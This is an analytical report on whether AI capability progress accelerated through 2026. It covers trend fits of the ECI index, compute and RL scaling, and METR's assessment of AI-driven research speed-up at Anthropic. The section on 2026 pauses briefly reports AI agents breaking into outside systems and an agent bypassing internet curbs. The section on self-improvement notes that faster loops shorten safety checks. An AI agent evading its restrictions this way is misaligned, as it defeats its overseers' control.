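The straight line and the one-off jump are 7 to 9 points too low, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate. The scores come from different editions of the index, but revisions to recent models' scores have been much smaller than this gap. The higher rate therefore lasted at least two years after the first reasoning models, and a single jump can't account for it. The two hinges and the smooth curve are all within a point, so the latest scores still don't show whether the rate rose once or is rising gradually.

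### The slow year after GPT-4

The apparent size of the speed-up depends on the earlier period, which includes an unusually slow year. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, non-reasoning models alone gained 11 points.

Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an average across both years. GPT-4 is the only one of the ten models on the fitted line from before 2024, so it strongly affects the rate. Refitting the line to the other nine raises the rate from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year.

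| Earlier period | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| All records from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

There is no good reason to exclude the flat year after GPT-4. But GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of other models, in which case the year was flat because the rest of the field was catching up, and the average since 2021 is the fairer comparison. GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Varying it across its 90% interval, with everything else unchanged, gives an earlier rate of between 4.7 and 8.8 points a year.

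By this calculation, reasoning models still start about 5 points higher than the nine later non-reasoning models, but they improve only about 30% faster. Part of the 2024 speed-up therefore began before reasoning models arrived. A doubling in the rate of progress since then is at the high end of what these scores support.

### Records and release schedules

All these trends use only record-setting models, which can exaggerate progress. Every score contains some random error, and a model is more likely to set a record when the error raises its score. Suppose several models are equally capable and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two scores will be about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 3.1 points too high. If the number of leading models grows from two to ten, the record will rise by about 2 points on average, even though the models are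 no more capable.

The larger number of developers adds a couple of points to the record over several years, but the record has risen by about 30 points since the first reasoning models. Having more developers could therefore explain only a small part of the speed-up.

Records also provide little data on quiet periods. A year in which no model beats the record adds no points to the fit, whereas a busy year may add ten. Epoch AI's dataset has six records in the 28 months before its break and eleven in the 19 months after.

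More frequent releases can look like acceleration. For example, if a developer's models improve steadily by 12 points a year and it releases one every January, its best public model is on average 6 points behind its current work. Switching to monthly releases shrinks the average gap to half a point. A chart of the best available model on each day would show an extra rise of 5.5 points during the switch, even though the models are improving no faster.

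Epoch AI's April study dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all four. The first version included every record, and the second included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third carried the record forward day by day. The fourth drew a straight line between one record and the next, so that a burst of releases counted no more than a quiet period of the same length.

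### Whether the line held in September 2026

Epoch AI downloaded the data for its latest trend on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The trend line predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of it.

Epoch AI built the interval by refitting the line in 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around it. The interval is so wide that the test is easy to pass. The existing record, held by Claude Fable 5, was 162.5, so any new record would be above the lower limit. Even if the rate had doubled to 28 points a year in early June, the trend would have reached only about 168.5 by September, still inside the interval. GPT-6 Astra's score fits a steady 14 points a year, but it doesn't rule out a recent acceleration.

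A single release can also quickly change how fast progress appears to be. The day before GPT-6 Astra came out, the record was 2.8 points below the trend line, and an observer could have suspected a slowdown.

November's releases provide another test of the trend. For 19 November, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the trend line gives a record of 168.3, with an interval of 164.7 to 174.4. A record above about 174 would be good evidence that the pace had risen again, while one near 168 would mean that the trend had continued for another quarter.

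### Could the present speed be temporary?

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits METR's data about as well as an exponential does. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its midpoint, where growth in hours is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. If this fit is right, growth was already slowing by the end of the data.

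They also proposed a model with two parts, in which a model's horizon depends on the quality of the base model and on its reasoning:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

One forecast fits separate S-curves over time to base models and reasoning. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, base models were already levelling off when reasoning took over, and time horizons will level off too unless another breakthrough arrives. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it.

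Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their average squared error in minutes. The single S-curve scored 27, the two-part model 204 and METR's exponential 340. This measure gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Predicting 6 minutes for GPT-3.5 instead of 0.6, a tenfold error, adds 29 to the total of squared errors, while predicting 119 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137, a 13% error, adds 324. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where equal percentage errors count equally, so measuring error in minutes puts it at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

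Later models provide a fairer test of the single S-curve, and they don't fit it. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint. METR's original figures were 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at its midpoint in June, and its ceiling must be about 200. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the study, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks. That estimate was very uncertain, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, but every leading model METR has measured since has a horizon far above 200 minutes.

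The two-part model is harder to test because its slowdown comes later. If base models have nearly levelled off, its ceiling is at most about twice the horizon it gives for June 2026. Continuing METR's seven-month doubling from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives about 6 hours by then, which implies a ceiling of about 12 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is much higher, at about a working week. The two models were measured on different task sets, and METR's first revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but a correction of that size would still leave the ceiling under 20 hours.

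The record ECI score has not levelled off either. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

The dates that Ge and colleagues estimated therefore look wrong, but their general argument still holds. They prove that if several technologies follow S-curves one after another and their effects multiply, the total grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, and then flattens. We would also expect a steady trend up to now if this account is right. Whether the trend continues depends on whether reasoning can still improve a lot and whether another technology will follow it, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer these questions.

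### How soon a real speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. In a typical run, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. The rate of improvement doubled at a chosen date. They then estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

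With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the increase, whether twofold, fourfold or eightfold, made little difference.

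The method also raised many false alarms. When the invented models improved at a constant rate, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Choosing the break after seeing the scores carries this risk because a search through many dates will often find one where the slope seems to change. If the chance of a real doubling in a given period were 20% and the method never missed one, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag a possible acceleration for further investigation.

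On the real scores, Ho and colleagues' method found a break in April 2024 and a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of 2. Detection would probably have been slower on real data than in the simulations, because the simulated data have 60 models a year, while Epoch AI's historical data have about 37. They also found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024, almost five months after the estimated break, would have been too low for the following year.

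Any acceleration that began in the autumn of 2026 would show up after a similar delay. Suppose the rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on 3 September, starting from Epoch AI's line. If the prediction interval keeps widening as it does up to January 2027, the record would take about six months to rise above the interval. With a 50% increase in the rate, it would take about 15 months.

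## Compute, algorithms and reinforcement learning as causes of the speed

A trend of 14 ECI points a year could last for years or end within months, depending on its causes, which have different costs and limits. Developers can train a model with more compute, or use better methods and data to get more from the same compute. They can also have the finished model do more computing each time it answers.

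### How the yearly factors multiply

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the growth comes from spending, with training costs rising 3.5 times a year. A dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth.

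Better methods multiply the effect of this compute. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, the new model will be as good as one trained the old way with 15 times last year's compute. Researchers call compute multiplied by these efficiency gains "effective compute". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that it grows more than 30 times a year, by multiplying 4.5 for compute, 3 for pretraining methods and 3 for post-training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate of 10 times.

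These factors are so large because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues use the formula

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from families of Llama models, which Meta trained in several sizes with the same methods. The average was 0.168 on their original scale. Converted to ECI points, their figures imply these yearly gains:

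| Change over a year | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows 5 times | 6.4 |
| Training compute grows 2.5 times | 3.7 |
| Budget stays fixed, chips get 49% better value | 1.6 |
| Methods improve at the estimated pace | 7.1 |

On these figures, compute and methods each contribute about half of the total gain of 13.5 points a year. The total is close to the measured trend, but that doesn't confirm the split, because the estimation method attributes to *b* any gain not explained by compute.

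The formula also shows why keeping a steady pace gets more expensive each year. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run and raises the budget 3.5 times a year will spend about $15 billion four years later. Each yearly increase, together with better chips, adds the same 6.4 points. If the developer stopped raising its budget, progress would slow by about a third, assuming its methods kept improving as before.

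### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that methods improve by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper on pretraining. It covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The high figure comes from Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). The ranges below are mostly 95% intervals, but those for Scher's and Epoch AI's own guesses are 80% intervals.

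| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Scher, median result | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | – |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57 times | – |
| Scher, overall guess | Catching up | 20 times | 2–200 |
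| Epoch AI, overall guess | All training | 10 times | 2–50 |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing score falls. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it is possible and can train on the earlier model's output. A 16-fold or 57-fold yearly fall in compute therefore doesn't mean that the best models gain that much from new methods.

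Scher's higher figure also depends heavily on one result. He drew a separate trend line for each of several score levels and averaged the slopes, and one line implied a roughly 30,000-fold fall per year. Without that line, his weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. One reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. When Scher left both models out, the average was 44, but the median was still 16. The median is the better figure to use because it was more stable.

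Ho and colleagues' estimate is sensitive to *k*. Two of their three Llama families gave efficiency gains of 4 and 5 times a year, but the third gave 20 times, because compute seemed to help those models less, so the estimate attributed more of their progress to better methods. They don't know why that family was different. Developers rarely publish their training compute, especially for post-training, so every estimate is based on little data.

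*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes far more of the progress to compute than to methods shared across the industry. It found that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while shared methods improved efficiency only 7.5-fold, so compute contributed more than four times as much on a logarithmic scale. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so private methods seem to matter a great deal.

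### Better data and larger scale

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out a problem with the faster estimates. If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Yet the two models' designs are fairly similar.

Better data could explain part of this. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons overstate the reduction in compute, though, because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

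Some methods also help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. That is a very long extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, some apparent progress in methods comes from using old discoveries with more compute. Slower growth in compute would then also reduce the gains from methods, and the one-third slowdown from a frozen budget would be an underestimate.

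Progress doesn't always need a larger training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 scored about 13 ECI points higher than GPT-4.5, and it came out less than six months later. Epoch AI expected that OpenAI would be unable to repeat this with GPT-6.

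### Reinforcement learning from a small base

A popular explanation for the faster pace since 2024 is that developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (RL). At first, RL was a small part of training. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

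Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that these gains took little additional compute only because RL used so little to begin with. The table extends his example, counting pretraining as 1 unit of compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

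The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, but the third makes it 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, with equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute. Ord thought in October 2025 that the other leading developers were not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, they could no longer scale up RL without greatly increasing total training compute.

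Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning (RL) uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times more compute for RL raised the score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more compute when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that matching the second gain through RL would take 10,000 times more RL compute, and that an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more.

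Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axis are weak evidence for this conclusion. RL methods can also improve. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much as a standard one from each increase in compute, though in much smaller training runs. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little, so o1 and o3 may be a poor guide to later models. The million-fold figure is therefore very uncertain, but the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on it.

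Research suggests that the returns to RL fade gradually. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that each doubling of RL compute improves performance by about the same amount over the range most developers can afford, with a plateau only much later. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, among small models, the best share of compute for RL rises with model size from about 20% to 28%. If the largest models also have a best share, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute once developers reach it. With total compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in RL compute would take 17 months, compared with about four months for OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3.

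Some developers are still far from that point. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model and that more RL compute kept improving results. That is a tiny sum for the largest American developers, who may have used up more of the cheap gains.

The ECI still showed no slowdown in September 2026, almost a year after Ord's warning. But the gains from RL may still have slowed if another source of progress made up the difference. OpenAI's base models, which have not yet been trained with RL, began improving much faster in early 2026. Todd also suggests, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the strength of Claude Mythos may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

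Reinforcement learning alone also doesn't explain the timing. Part of the speed-up seems to have begun months before o1-preview, so better data or more training compute probably contributed.

### Whether newer models just cost more to run

RL also teaches models to use longer reasoning well. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model before answering, and most of its gain came from this extra length. Training cost only about 1% more, but running the model with the longer reasoning cost 30 times as much. Ord expects this extra expense to last because a developer pays for training once but pays for answers every time someone uses the model.

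A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by letting it think longer, so a record score can hide the added cost of running the model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

The cost of reaching any given score falls quickly once a model has first reached it. Epoch AI's reply to Ord compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years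 later.

Prices per token can be misleading. If the price halves but a new model uses five times as many tokens, the task costs 2.5 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, and found a slower decline than earlier studies of token prices had. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that after they removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the remaining gain from better methods was about threefold per year.

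Old capabilities are getting cheaper, but the newest ones may still depend on ever higher spending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model can cost more per task just because it is doing larger tasks. If a person charges $100 an hour and a model does the same work for 3% of the price, the model costs $6 for a task that takes the person two hours and $120 for one that takes 40. Spending per task rises 20-fold, but the model still costs 3% as much as the person.

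That 3% is Redwood Research's rough estimate for tasks at a model's 50% time horizon, and it has not risen as horizons have grown. If it leaves out failed attempts, counting them would only double it to 6%, though an employer would also have to pay someone to check the work. Ord's own comparisons also suggest that longer thinking doesn't account for all of the newer models' gains. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score. Higher spending probably explains much of the first jump to reasoning models, but less of the progress since.

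### Chips, power and money

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Training compute has grown 5 times a year, so if runs stay the same length, the largest run's share of new chips has to double every year. At that rate, a share of 5% would reach 80% in four years.

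For now, leading developers can gain compute by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that this will continue through 2026, but that the developers may hold a much larger share of AI compute within a few years. After that, growth in their compute would depend on total chip production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if their compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the increase over five years would be only about 100-fold.

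Ho and colleagues' formula implies that slowing compute growth from 5 to 2.5 times a year would reduce progress by about 2.8 ECI points a year, or a fifth of the current pace. The reduction would be larger if better methods also depend on scale.

A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the computing power of the largest site will grow only a little more than twofold a year, so developers will have to spread training over several sites or run it for longer to keep training compute growing fivefold a year.

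Money is less likely to be the first limit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In June, however, it had found that five of the largest technology companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. They would then have to fund further growth partly from savings or outside investors.

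Developers also need the same chips for training and for serving paying customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warned in May that a shortage was likely if demand kept growing, especially demand for AI agents that do long tasks. Better hardware has eased this somewhat. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November that the capacity to run such agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

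METR looked for these limits inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and saw no sign that compute, algorithms or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

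According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, however, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, progress can speed up even if compute grows at a steady rate.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed some of their own work in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped other training that let its most capable models use tools, as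 the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Pauses this short would hardly show in the measured trend. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, while a single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points. Even three months of lost progress would be only 3.5 points. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the September pause.

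Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. A longer pause by all the leading developers would affect the trend much more than the pauses so far. If only one developer stopped, the record would still rise whenever a competitor released a better model.

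## Whether AI systems are speeding up the making of their successors

Developers now use their own AI models to write code, set up experiments and analyse results. If this speeds up research, each model helps produce the next one sooner, and the next one can help even more. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). She points out that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. The Indian Express uses the term more strictly, for an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement.

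METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI development. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic's staff think AI makes them about 12 times faster, and progress in the best publicly available models shows no speed-up in 2026.

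### From a faster researcher to a faster company

Researchers' work is only part of improving a model. In a hypothetical ten-day experiment, four days are spent waiting for a training run to finish. The table shows what happens if AI makes some or all of the human work 12 times faster.

| Stage | Without AI | Coding 12 times faster | All human work 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 days | 0.3 days | 0.3 days |
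| Planning and interpreting | 2 days | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Waiting for the training run | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Total | 10 days | 6.3 days | 4.5 days |
| Speed-up of the experiment | – | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |

Even if the human work took no time, the experiment would still take four days, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.5 times. Running more experiments at once would help only if the company had spare chips.

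The effect shrinks again at the level of the whole company, because some progress comes from using more compute. By Ho and colleagues' figures, growth in training compute adds about 6.4 ECI points a year and better methods add about 7.1. If a 12-fold gain for each researcher made research on methods go 2.2 times as fast, and compute kept growing as before, the total would rise from 13.5 to about 22 points a year, so the company's models would improve only 1.6 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a company whose models improve 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at the same rate as before must be improving its methods about 2.7 times as fast.

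The ten-day example leaves out the fact that researchers can also change what they work on. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Faster coding is more valuable to researchers who can use it to test ideas they would otherwise have dropped.

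Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more researchers were getting done from the amount of code they produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

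Under a standard formula from economics, if coding has a weight of *s* in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^*s*, which is 2 if *s* is one third and 2.8 if it is one half. The result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the code. If half of the new lines were padding, useful code would have grown only fourfold, and with a weight of one third, output would have grown 1.6 times.

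### What researchers say about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, which The Indian Express reports was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

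Answers to a survey that METR (2026) published in May varied considerably with the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if AI mostly speeds up tasks that people would otherwise have given low priority. METR suspected that even these answers were too high.

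Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition. A fourfold gain, which it calls "4x serial labor acceleration", would mean that AI help is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. A typical researcher who reports a 12-fold gain is probably thinking of the tasks they give to the model.

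### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR therefore looked for direct evidence that models were improving faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

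Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- training compute in each area
- records of how efficient pretraining and RL had become
- headcount, and which staff members had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code produced across the company and in some research teams
- spending on running AI agents over time
- internal surveys and analyses of how much AI was helping

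METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR would like.

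Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

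### How much faster Anthropic's index is rising

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with ECI scores.

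In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the analysis could include models that Anthropic never released.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 times, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

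The choice of benchmarks can also change the scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used before. The scores of all the earlier models on the chart also shifted slightly, as abstatisticalconsulting noticed in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

METR used both AECI and the redacted evidence to reach its overall conclusion. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

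### A jump or a lasting rise

A single unusually good model could have produced much of the increase. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its best models up to Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) had improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above that trend, within the margin of error, but Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

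If progress had otherwise continued at the old rate, Mythos Preview's jump would have raised the year's gain from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times as much. A rate 1.9 times the old one corresponds to about 26 points, so Mythos Preview alone could explain roughly half of the extra progress, and later models must account for the rest.

Those later models are mostly unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change, but thinks the internal models rule this out. METR was more cautious, saying that the internal models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump. METR's wording seems about right, because the scores come from a few months of work at one company.

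### Why METR credits AI

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which leaves better methods, data, hiring and AI assistance as possible causes of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The argument, as Rodriguez outlines it, is that a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The argument is strongest for a dataset or a breakthrough, whose effect should fade once the company has used it. Hiring is harder to rule out, since a company can keep adding people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had Anthropic's headcount data, but the published version leaves out most of the reasoning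 behind the 80%.

Anthropic staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. They told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These accounts are consistent with a loop in which people still do the hardest work, but they don't independently support the 80% figure.

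The figure is also easy to misread, because Anthropic's pace can double without AI alone having doubled it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would have multiplied that pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

### Anthropic's own figures

This difference matters because Anthropic has set a warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development much more closely.

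Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

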